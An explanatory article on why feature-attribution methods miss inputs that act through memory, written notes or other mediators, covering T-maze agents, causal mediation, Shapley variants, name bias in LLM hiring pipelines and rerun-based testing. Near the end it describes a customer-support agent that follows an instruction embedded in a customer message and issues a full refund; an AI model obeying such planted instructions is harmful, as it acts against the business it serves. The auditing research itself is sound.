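# Detecting inputs that influence an AI system only indirectly

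## What it means for an input to matter indirectly

An input influences an AI system indirectly when it changes something else, such as the system's memory or a note the system writes, and that change then alters the system's decision. To find out what a system responded to, researchers often use feature attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to an output. When applied to the step where the system decides, these methods can give an input that determined the decision ten steps earlier a score of zero, the same score they give an input the system ignores.

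For example, an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) might start in a corridor that ends at a junction. At step 0 a light shows green or red. The light then goes off, the agent moves down the corridor, and at step 10 it turns left or right. It turns left with probability 0.95 after green and 0.05 after red. The agent also sees the colour of the wall, which varies from run to run but doesn't affect what it does. If we score inputs only by their effect through what the agent sees at step 10, the light's earlier colour gets zero because the light is off by then, and the wall's colour gets zero too. Yet switching the light from red to green raises the chance of a left turn by 0.90.

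This is a simple version of the T-maze, a memory test that dates back to work by Bakker in 2001 and is used for reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn from reward). *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a T-maze with a hallway of length 10, where only the first square reveals which side of the junction holds the reward. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins many such corridors end to end, so the agent must overwrite each old cue with a new one.

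The agent's *policy* is the function that maps what it currently observes and remembers to an action. For a language model, the action is choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Latent state* is information that the system carries between an input and a decision but that is not itself an input at the decision step, such as the agent's memory of the light. That memory is also a *mediator*, a variable that an input changes and that in turn changes the outcome. An input's *direct attribution* is the score it gets at the decision step when every mediator is held at its recorded value. With the memory of green held fixed, changing the light at step 0 cannot alter the turn, so the light scores zero.

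Memory of this kind can be needed long before it affects behaviour. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees two cues, one for how to grasp an object and one for where to put it, and then has to wait. While it waits, its correct action does not depend on either cue, but its memory must hold two bits, one for each cue. It needs only one bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

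### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly. The agent's graph is light → memory → turn. No chain of arrows leads from the wall to the turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that directness is relative to the set of variables in the model. The light has no direct influence on the turn in this graph, but it would be a direct cause if the graph left out memory.

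A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes plus noise. The noise stands for every influence that the model leaves out. The simplest equations that produce the agent's behaviour are these, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh in each run:

- memory = colour of the light at step 0
- turn = left if *U* < 0.95 and the memory is green, or if *U* < 0.05 and the memory is red; otherwise right

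An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. The usual notation is *do*(light = green). On the graph, an intervention removes the arrows into the variable.

Setting a variable's value can give a very different answer from observing it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If someone else decided whether she ate one, the chance would be 0.26 either way, because the banana has no effect on the deficiency.

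The wall's colour could be misleading in the same way. Suppose green and red lights are equally common, and the corridors' builder painted the wall brown in 90 per cent of the green-light runs and 10 per cent of the red-light runs, and white in the rest. In the logs, the agent turns left in 86 per cent of runs with a brown wall and 14 per cent of runs with a white one. If an experimenter paints the wall at random, the agent turns left in 50 per cent of runs with either colour.

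A *counterfactual* concerns one particular run that has already happened. Say the light was green and the agent turned left. Would it have turned left had the light been red? The calculation takes three steps:

1. Use the record to narrow down the noise. A left turn after green means that *U* was below 0.95.
2. Override the equation for the light and set it to red.
3. Work through the equations again with the narrowed noise. A left turn now needs *U* below 0.05, which has probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

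An intervention on a fresh run would give 0.05. The counterfactual differs only slightly here, but it depends on more than the two probabilities. Other equations that fit 0.95 and 0.05 equally well would give answers anywhere from 0 to 0.053, and the range can be far wider. In the encyclopedia's example of a man who developed lung cancer after exposure to asbestos, the data show only that the probability he would have escaped the disease without the asbestos is between 0.45 and 1. Experimenters can often observe the counterfactual outcome in software by running a program twice with the same random numbers, which they can't do with patients.

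### The effects of the light

The *total effect* of an input is the change in the outcome when the input changes and everything downstream is allowed to change as a result. Changing the light from red to green raises the probability of a left turn from 0.05 to 0.95, a total effect of 0.90.

To measure the *direct effect*, we change the input but keep the mediator at its baseline value. If we show the agent a green light, then at step 10 give it the memory from a red run, it still turns left with probability 0.05, so the direct effect is zero. To measure the *indirect effect*, we leave the light red and give the agent the memory it would have had after green. It now turns left with probability 0.95, so the indirect effect is 0.90.

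| Input | Direct attribution at step 10 | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explained why measuring an indirect effect requires something like swapping memories between runs. An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediators constant, but there is no variable to hold constant that would remove the direct effect and leave the indirect one. Pearl's solution was to keep the input at its baseline and give the mediator the value it would have taken if the input had changed.

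For the light, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This isn't true in general, because a direct and a mediated change can interact. The two effects can also have opposite signs, so the total could be small even when both are large. Pearl takes an example from the philosopher Hesslow, in which a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis.

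### Where the influence can travel

In the corridor the mediator is memory. Mediators in real systems fall into four kinds, and a system may use several together.

Memory and activations are inside the system. A recurrent network stores information about the past in a set of numbers that it updates at every step. Hidden activations are the intermediate numbers that any neural network computes between input and output. Measuring only part of this internal state can be misleading. In the robot task that needs two bits of memory, Li and colleagues measured only 1.06 bits from a coarse readout of a recurrent network, because the rest was in the part of the state they had not measured.

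An input's influence can also pass through visible text. A language model may write out its reasoning, a plan or a summary, and later steps then depend on that text.

The environment can also be a mediator. An agent with no memory could drift toward the left wall after a green light and then turn toward the nearer wall at the junction. To prevent this, the T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) stops the player from acting on the cue for a set number of steps and then moves it to the centre of the maze, so that its position does not depend on the colour. In a different task, where agents had to collect objects that matched a coloured column, *Explain My Surprise* (2022) reports that an agent without memory could learn to keep the column in sight the whole time. Physical processes can be mediators too. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues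 (2022) use a controller that waters crops, where humidity affects the controller's choice both directly and through the weight of the crop.

Finally, an input can matter indirectly through another agent, as when one agent's message changes what a second agent does and the second agent's action changes the result. In Pearl's business example, a firm considers whether to hide a decision from a competitor, and the answer depends on how much of the decision's effect would come through the competitor's reaction.

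Because these routes can operate at the same time, blocking one of them does not show whether the input matters. If the corridor agent both remembered the colour and drifted toward a wall, it could still turn correctly after an experimenter erased its memory.

### What an auditor can miss

An auditor who takes a zero to mean "the system does not use this input" would wrongly conclude that the corridor agent does not use the light. That mistake does little harm, but in hiring or lending it could lead the auditor to miss a system's use of a person's race or sex.

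Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) warned in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* that an attribute can affect outcomes even when the model never refers to it. Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of the decision but used the zip code, which predicts race well in a segregated area. The zip code is a proxy for race and not strictly a mediator. Changing the race on one application doesn't change its zip code, so rerunning the lender's model would give the same result. Adler and colleagues instead alter the other columns of the data until they no longer predict the attribute, then measure how much accuracy the model loses.

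In a hiring pipeline that scores applicants from summaries of their résumés, the summary is a mediator. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had language models read résumés and write four-sentence summaries, with three factual sentences and a final one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. Another model call then scored the applicant's fit from 1 to 10. Each application came in eight versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a race and a sex. The first name appeared in 0.4 per cent of the summaries and the surname in none. A judge that read only the summary therefore almost never saw the name, so attribution at the judge's step would almost always have had no name to score.

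The scores still differed between versions of the same application. When GPT-4o-mini judged from the assessing sentence alone, its scores varied by two points or more in 14.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.4 per cent when it read the résumés. For Gemma, a smaller open model, the figures were 20.6 and 8.1 per cent. When the judges read full summaries, both rates were close to those for résumés. No group consistently scored better or worse on the assessing sentence, and Nghiem and colleagues observe that an ordinary audit of group averages would give the assessing sentence "a clean bill of health".

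Some of this spread is noise. Between 72 and 88 per cent of the large shifts in wording after a name swap occurred in applications whose wording also shifted considerably when only the random seed changed. A change in score after a name swap is therefore weak evidence about the name's influence until the auditor knows how much the score changes when the same application is rerun.

An auditor also has to decide which effect to measure. Pearl quotes a 1996 American court ruling under which an employment case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same". This tests the direct effect. In Pearl's discussion the mediator is the applicant's qualifications, and the employer is not responsible for influence that runs through them. In the pipeline the mediator is a summary written by the employer's own software.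 If "everything else" includes the summary, the test holds it fixed, and the name can have almost no direct effect. If it includes only the résumé, all influence through the summary counts as direct. The second reading seems better for an auditor of the pipeline, since the summary is part of the employer's decision process and not a fact about the applicant.

Studies disagree on how large name effects are in practice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found bias from cues as slight as a college affiliation, with no visible sign of it in the models' written reasoning. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered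 replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and whether a model was asked to rate or rank applicants had effects comparable in size to the demographic ones.

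## Why attribution at the policy's input reports zero

An attribution method needs a function to explain. For an agent, researchers usually choose the policy at a single step. In the corridor, that is the policy at step 10, whose inputs don't include the light at step 0.

The zero therefore doesn't come from a weakness in one scoring rule. Gradient saliency, perturbation saliency, integrated gradients and Shapley values all produce it.

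### How the scores are computed

Gradient saliency scores an input by the slope |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and all the others are held fixed. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a linear approximation of the network's causal structure. For an agent with memory, the inputs held fixed include its memory.

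Perturbation saliency makes an actual change to the input and measures the result. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents with a recurrent memory to play Atari games from the screen. To score a region of the screen, they blurred it and measured how far the policy's raw outputs moved:

score = ½ ‖outputs on the original frames − outputs on the altered frames‖²

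The alterations change only the frame at the current step, so the memory the agent built from earlier frames stays the same.

As the ball approached in Pong, the attribution map for one strong agent highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs little information from each frame. But an agent that had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map as an agent that never used the ball.

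Greydanus and colleagues knew that their maps left out memory and ran a preliminary test of it. They shrank the agent's memory vector by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The test gives one number for the whole memory and doesn't identify the frames that shaped it. The researchers also caution that the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

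Later methods produce maps that explain the current image better, but they still give earlier images no score. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to pick out the parts of the current image that lead an agent to its chosen action. In Super Mario Bros, the agent chose the same action 95.9 per cent of the time when images were masked according to the network's maps, compared with 16.9 per cent for maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method.

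Integrated gradients compare an input *x* with a baseline *x*′, such as a blank image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by how far each feature moved:

scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) lists the properties that this formula satisfies. The two relevant here are *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), and *sensitivity*, which means that an input on which *f* does not depend gets a score of zero. If *f* is the policy at step 10 with its memory fixed, it does not depend on the light, so by sensitivity the light gets a score of zero.

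Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players. To score an input, we start with no inputs known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the average output changes when this input's turn comes. The score is the average of that change over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of inputs revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only those inputs are known and the rest vary at random. In the corridor, suppose we fix the memory at green and apply the method to what the agent sees at step 10. The chance of a left turn is 0.95 whichever inputs we reveal, so every input scores zero. Completeness still holds, because the output and the baseline are both 0.95. But if red and green lights are equally common, the average chance of a left turn over all runs is 0.50, and the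 method attributes none of the 0.45 difference.

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, discuss three ways to apply Shapley values to a recurrent network. One is to freeze the hidden state, as above. Another is to treat the hidden state as one extra feature, which gives a single score to the entire past. The third, which they adopt, is to alter events anywhere in the sequence and let the network recompute its hidden state. In the corridor, with the light's colour drawn at random when it is unknown, the three give these results:

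| Treatment of memory | Score for memory | Score for the light |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | none | 0 |
| One extra feature | 0.45 | 0 |
| Recomputed from the altered sequence | none | 0.45 |

Bento and colleagues applied their method to a recurrent model that a fraud-detection company used to spot bank account takeovers. When the model flagged an account, the most recent event contributed on average only 41 per cent of the score, so an analyst who froze the hidden state would have left more than half of it unexplained. The explanations also gave unusually high weight to the client's age, and a later audit found that the model made more false accusations against older clients.

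### The missing factors

The chain rule shows exactly what a gradient at the decision step leaves out. Let *o*ₜ be the agent's observation at step *t*, *m*ₜ the memory it carries into that step, and *a*ₜ its action. The agent consists of two functions, a policy π and a memory update *g*:

- *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)
- *m*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Derivatives need quantities that vary smoothly, so suppose that the light's hue can take any value between red and green, that the memory is a number, and that the action is a steering angle. We can then compare two derivatives:

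- at the decision step: ∂*a*₁₀/∂*o*₁₀ = ∂π/∂*o*₁₀, with *m*₁₀ fixed
- through the memory: d*a*₁₀/d*o*₀ = ∂π/∂*m*₁₀ · ∂*m*₁₀/∂*m*₉ · … · ∂*m*₂/∂*m*₁ · ∂*m*₁/∂*o*₀

The second derivative is a product of eleven factors, none of which appears in the first. The factor ∂*m*₁/∂*o*₀ measures how strongly the light affects the memory at the start, the nine middle factors measure how much of the memory survives each step, and ∂π/∂*m*₁₀ measures how strongly the final memory affects the action. If the memory starts as an exact copy of the hue, keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step and affects the action with a slope of 2, the product is 2 × 0.9⁹ × 1, or about 0.77. A gradient taken at step 10 with the memory held fixed is zero with respect to the light.

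Some inputs are present both early and late. For an input *x* that the agent can see throughout the run, the full derivative has two terms:

d*a*₁₀/d*x* = ∂π/∂*o*₁₀ · d*o*₁₀/d*x* + ∂π/∂*m*₁₀ · d*m*₁₀/d*x*

A gradient taken at the decision step includes only the direct part of the first term, so its score may be too small, too large, or of the wrong sign.

An input can also influence the agent through the environment. If the agent drifts toward a wall after a green light, the light changes what the agent sees at step 10. Software can compute the derivative through the memory automatically by differentiating through all the steps of the network, but it usually can't do the same for the environment, because most games and physical settings don't supply derivatives.

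### A score that includes indirect effects

Wang and colleagues made this argument for reinforcement learning in 2022 and proposed a score that lets other variables respond. They describe their method as the first to explain an agent's actions by the causal importance of its states over time, but *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already looked for causal relations between past observations and decisions.

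Their clearest case is a toy model with three state features, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, and an action *A*. Leaving out the action's own noise, the relevant equations are:

- *A* = *c*₁*S*₁ + *c*₂*S*₂² + *c*₃*S*₃
- *S*₂ = *c*₁₂*S*₁ + *U*₂

The *c*'s are constants and *U*₂ is noise. *S*₁ affects the action directly and also through *S*₂. Saliency raises *S*₁ by a small amount δ, keeps *S*₂ where it was, and divides the change in the action by δ. The result is *c*₁. Wang and colleagues let *S*₂ change as well, which gives:

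*c*₁ + *c*₂*c*₁₂(*c*₁₂(2*s*₁ + δ) + 2*u*₂)

Lower-case letters stand for the values at the moment being explained. To see the difference, take *c*₁ = 0, so that *S*₁ has no direct effect, with *c*₂ = *c*₁₂ = 1, *s*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 0 and δ = 0.1:

1. *S*₁ rises from 1 to 1.1.
2. *S*₂ follows it from 1 to 1.1.
3. *S*₂² rises from 1 to 1.21, so the action rises by 0.21.
4. Dividing by δ gives a score of 2.1. Saliency gives 0.

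An input's effect on the action when the other input is held fixed can also have the opposite sign from its effect when the other input responds. In a sensitivity test, Wang and colleagues set *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = −2 and *c*₁₂ = 2, with *s*₁ = 0.50 and *s*₂ = 0.86. Raising *S*₁ slightly then increases the action at a rate of 1 if *S*₂ stays fixed, but lowers it at a rate of about 5.9 if *S*₂ responds. Their published score is an absolute value, so it would show the larger size but not the change of sign.

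Real systems don't come with such equations, so Wang and colleagues estimate them. They start with a causal graph that they assume is correct, and fit an equation for each variable to logs of the agent's behaviour. They also assume that noise is added to each equation, which lets them recover it by subtracting the predicted value from the recorded one. They then do the same counterfactual calculation as for the light, using the estimated equations. If the graph or the fitted equations are wrong, the scores will be biased. Wang and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly on images, which have too many interacting variables.

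Their crop-watering controller shows how an influence can be absent from the policy's inputs altogether. The controller follows this rule:

irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6

On the day Wang and colleagues analyse, radiation is 0.70, humidity 0.12 and crop weight 0.44, which gives irrigation of 0.67. Rain is not an input to the irrigation rule, so saliency gives it no score. But each day's humidity is 0.3 times the previous day's plus 0.7 times the rainfall. At these values, irrigation falls by 0.60 for each unit of humidity, so it falls by 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42, for each unit of rain, not counting any effect through crop weight. Their method gives rain a score. It also scores humidity and radiation higher than saliency does, because both affect crop weight.

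In another test, a car has to cover a fixed distance as quickly as possible and stop at the end. It observes its speed, its position (the distance from the start) and the distance left. It accelerates fully until the distance left falls to the distance it would need to stop from top speed, then brakes fully. This rule uses only the distance left, so saliency gives position a score of zero throughout the trip. In Wang and colleagues' graph, position determines the distance left, and the scores for both peak at 0.502 between time steps 303 and 322, around the switch to braking.

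The score of 0.502 matters mainly because it is above zero. Its exact size means little, because the car has in effect two actions and the score is therefore a fixed jump divided by δ. A larger δ gives a lower peak spread over more time steps.

The two methods give the same score to a feature that affects no other feature, provided the policy is deterministic and there is no noise. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they differed only for the craft's position and angle, which also influence the action by affecting whether the legs touch the ground.

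### Zeros from small changes

Some zeros are misleading even when other variables can respond. Wang and colleagues distinguish an input with no causal path to the action from one that has a path but doesn't alter the action when changed slightly. Both score zero when the agent chooses among a few discrete actions.

The car's speed at the previous time step scores zero throughout the trip, although the equations of motion make its current position depend on that speed. This is probably because a small change in speed over one time step moves the car too little to alter when it brakes.

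The problem is more obvious in Blackjack. The agent observes the total of its hand, whether it holds a usable ace, and the dealer's visible card, then draws or stops. Adding one point to the total leaves the decision unchanged at most steps, so the total usually scores zero even though it is central to whether to draw.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a second score based on the *Q-value*, the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. They change the feature, let the other features and the action respond, and divide the change in Q-value by δ. The hand now has a positive score even where the decision stays the same.

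They also used this score to trace influence over several steps by chaining copies of the Blackjack graph. The hand and the dealer's card had about the same score however far back they were changed, because an extra point in the hand at any step usually carries through to the end. Earlier actions scored lower than recent ones. These results describe influence on expected reward, which does not have to pass through the agent's decision.

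Pests, for instance, reduce a crop's yield and therefore the Q-value, but they don't affect how much the controller waters. Wang and colleagues give a numerical version in which the reward is 100*S*₂ + *aS*₁ and the action *a* lies between −1 and 1. The best policy chooses −1 when *S*₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, so it ignores *S*₂. But *S*₂ has a Q-value score of 100, while *S*₁ has a score of 1 when its sign stays the same. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default, with the Q-value score as a supplement.

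In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a different reason for using rewards. They argue that matching an agent's actions explains its neural network rather than the agent, which was trained to earn reward. If a car avoids a collision equally well by moving left by 0.12 or 0.15, features that account only for that difference are a distraction.

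Their method masks parts of what the policy sees, while the environment keeps its true state, and compares the reward for the resulting action with the original reward. This should avoid the problem with pests, since masking them would change neither the watering nor the yield. But the method tests only features in the current observation, so it would not detect the light.

### Should attribution count indirect influence?

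Some researchers would say that saliency gives the correct result for the car. The controller reads only the remaining distance, so the car would brake at the same moment if an engineer disconnected the position sensor. If attribution is supposed to describe the function as it is, position should score zero.

Janzing and colleagues make the best case for this view. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into a program. Two features may always move together in the world, but we can change one number in the program without changing the other. They argue that we should do this to learn what the program does, and that the causal relations between the features outside the computer are irrelevant.

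Janzing and colleagues' simplest example is the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. The function ignores *x*₂. Some versions of Shapley values fill in unknown features using what the known ones predict, so learning that *x*₂ is 1 reveals that *x*₁ is 1 too. As a result, *x*₂ gets a score of 1/4 when both are 1. Drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones gives *x*₂ a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues recommend this second version, called *marginal* Shapley values. They also found it more accurate in experiments with linear functions, where they could calculate the correct scores.

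Another reason for doubt in the car example is that the car's position and the distance left always add up to the length of the trip, so each can be calculated from the other. Wang and colleagues reply that the path the car has travelled physically causes the measurement of the distance left. But someone could draw the causal arrow in the opposite direction, and position's score would drop to zero without any change to the car or its controller. Because the score depends on this choice, it is weak evidence about the controller.

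*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) replies to Janzing and colleagues that marginal Shapley values "can only represent direct effects", and so assign zero to root causes such as a genetic marker that acts through other features. Its alternative treats revealing a feature as an intervention, so when we fill in the unknown features, the ones it causes shift accordingly.

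"Causal Shapley Values" gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, *f* = β*x*₂. The season *x*₁ affects the temperature *x*₂, which is α*x*₁ on average. Marginal Shapley values give the season zero credit. Causal Shapley values give it ½αβ*x*₁, which is half the credit for its indirect effect, and give the rest to the temperature. If *x*₂ caused *x*₁ instead, *x*₁ would get zero.

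Heskes and colleagues also trained a model on real rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which were both about 13°C and had predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

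Both sides can be right about the bike rentals because they are explaining different things. Janzing and colleagues explain only the program, which is what an engineer looking for a faulty sensor needs. A planner who wants to know why rentals fell needs the explanation from Heskes and colleagues, which also covers the world the program's data comes from.

Janzing and colleagues' argument doesn't support a zero for the light in the corridor, because the link from the light to the memory is part of the agent's own program. They would explain an algorithm by setting its inputs, and the algorithm that produced the turn ran from step 0 to step 10. If we take that whole run as the function, the light is one of its inputs, and its marginal Shapley value is 0.45. The light gets zero only if we treat step 10 alone as the algorithm.

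Causal Shapley values share credit along a chain, so the light's score depends on how many mediators we list as features. If we list the light and the final memory, each gets half of 0.45, or 0.225. If we list the light and the memory at each of the ten later steps, each of the eleven features gets about 0.04. An auditor could easily dismiss a score that small, even though the light determines the rest of the chain.

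An *asymmetric* version avoids this by revealing causes before their effects, which gives the light the full 0.45. But Heskes and colleagues show that it can be unstable. They consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4. If we specify that the first input comes before the second, even though neither influences the other, the first input's score falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. Both versions also need at least a partial causal order of the features, which the order of the time steps provides for an agent's memory.

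### High scores can mislead too

Researchers often infer more from saliency maps than which pixels affect the current action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experiments.

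Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations. They used a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as an object's position, instead of blurring pixels. The game then drew a normal screen from the altered state.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, where players use a ball to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that agents have learned to aim at it. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be highlighted. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. It also did not carry over when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the map did not show a general ability to aim at tunnels.

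In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: intermittently resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the display stayed much the same. The correlations between the changes in saliency and the changes in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. One would expect this if saliency measures sensitivity at a single step, since reward depends on how the effects of many actions build up through the game.

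The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to and further from the player and found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (−0.063 to 0.039).

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments mostly concern high scores rather than zeros, and use agents without recurrent memory. They warn that repeated changes to the game would work less well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes.

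Attribution also has mathematical limits, even for inputs that the function uses directly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and *linear* can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP are both complete and linear.

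The one-input functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² help show why. Both equal 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0, and 1 at the input, *x* = 1, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in each case. But increasing the input slightly from 1 raises *f* and lowers *g*, so we can't tell from the score alone which will happen.

The theorems do not rule out learning how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining what one wants to know, and show that evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than complex attribution methods. For the corridor agent, this means testing whether it would turn the other way if the light were a different colour, and the evaluation has to start at step 0.

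## Changing the input and rerunning the system

To find out whether the light matters, we can run the corridor again from step 0 with the other colour and see which way the agent turns. Everything after the light can respond to the change, so this measures the total effect. A *rollout* is one complete run of a system from a chosen point to the outcome, and the test compares two sets of rollouts:

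1. List every channel through which the input could reach the outcome. For the light, these are what the agent sees, what it remembers and where it walks.
2. Choose an outcome and a time horizon, such as the turn at step 10.
3. Choose a replacement for the input, such as a red light instead of a green one.
4. Run the system many times with the original input and many times with the replacement. Start each run no later than the moment the input appears, and let everything downstream respond.
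5. Compare the two distributions of outcomes.

In 1,000 runs with each colour, we would expect about 950 left turns after green and 50 after red, which gives an effect of 0.90. Repainting the wall would leave the number of left turns about the same. The number of runs needed to support a claim of "no effect" depends on the smallest effect that would matter.

An agent built on a language model has more channels through which an input can act. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The message could act through the conversation history, the model's own plan or the order record. If the order record still shows the first run's refund, the second run starts from a different state. Shah's demonstrations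 use mock tools, so reruns don't issue real refunds. Physical systems, such as a robot and its control loop, are harder to reset.

When the outcome is text, we need a way to compare two sets of answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) draws the same number of answers from the original and the changed prompt and measures how far apart the two sets are in meaning. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large. Even if the test finds no difference, the answers could differ in ways the chosen measure of meaning doesn't capture.

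### Replaying a recording blocks the path

A common mistake is to change the input but then feed the system memories, text or surroundings recorded from the original run. Suppose we record a run with a green light. If we edit the first frame to show red, then load the saved memory at step 10 and ask the policy for an action, the policy is still using the memory from the green run.

| After changing the light from green to red | Memory at step 10 | Chance of a left turn | Change from the green run |
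|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything from step 0 | red | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Replay the recorded memory | green | 0.95 | 0 |

The second version repeats the error of attribution at the decision step, although it looks like an experiment on the light.

A partial replay can fail too. We could edit only the first recorded frame, then feed the agent the whole recording and let it rebuild its memory. That gives the right answer for the corridor agent, but not for the memoryless agent that drifts toward a wall. Whatever colour we put in the first frame, the recorded frames still show the left wall close by, so this agent still turns left. Bento and colleagues' method for recurrent networks recomputes memory but keeps the other recorded events, so it would detect the light's influence only on the corridor agent.

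*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) used recordings to estimate how an agent would perform without some of its parts. For instance, it estimated the agent's score without a validation step by multiplying the original score by the fraction of attempts that would have been correct without it. The paper acknowledges that an unchecked error could change later actions and observations, so the true loss is probably larger.

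Replaying the part of the run before the change is harmless and saves computation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats an agent's recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue on its own. Some tools rerun only some of the steps after the change. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a tool called CausalFlow reruns the later steps where it can and predicts them where it can't. The accuracy of the predicted steps depends on the predictor.

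### Choosing the replacement

Deleting an input tests whether its presence matters, and is reasonable when the system often runs without that input. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent receives at one step, then reruns the agent from there. Deleting the light would be more questionable, because an agent that has always started with a light might react to how unusual it is to have none. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) rejects removing steps from an agent's run for a similar reason.

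Randomising the input averages over the values it might take. But if green and red are equally common, half of the random draws return the colour the run already had, so the average change is 0.45, half the full contrast. The problem is worse when we randomise one of the agent's own decisions. If the policy always makes the same choice at that point, redrawing it changes nothing and the measured effect is zero, however important the decision was. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redraw differed from the original, since a zero effect when no redraw differed is "the absence of a measurement".

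Replacing an input with a specific alternative shows how the system's output differs between the two, and can isolate the effect of one property of the input. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose actions using a stored history of past actions and their scores. Exchanging scores between actions changed the models' decisions, but moving intact pairs of actions and scores to other places in the history did not. Deleting a record could not have separated these effects, because it would have removed the action, its score and its position together.

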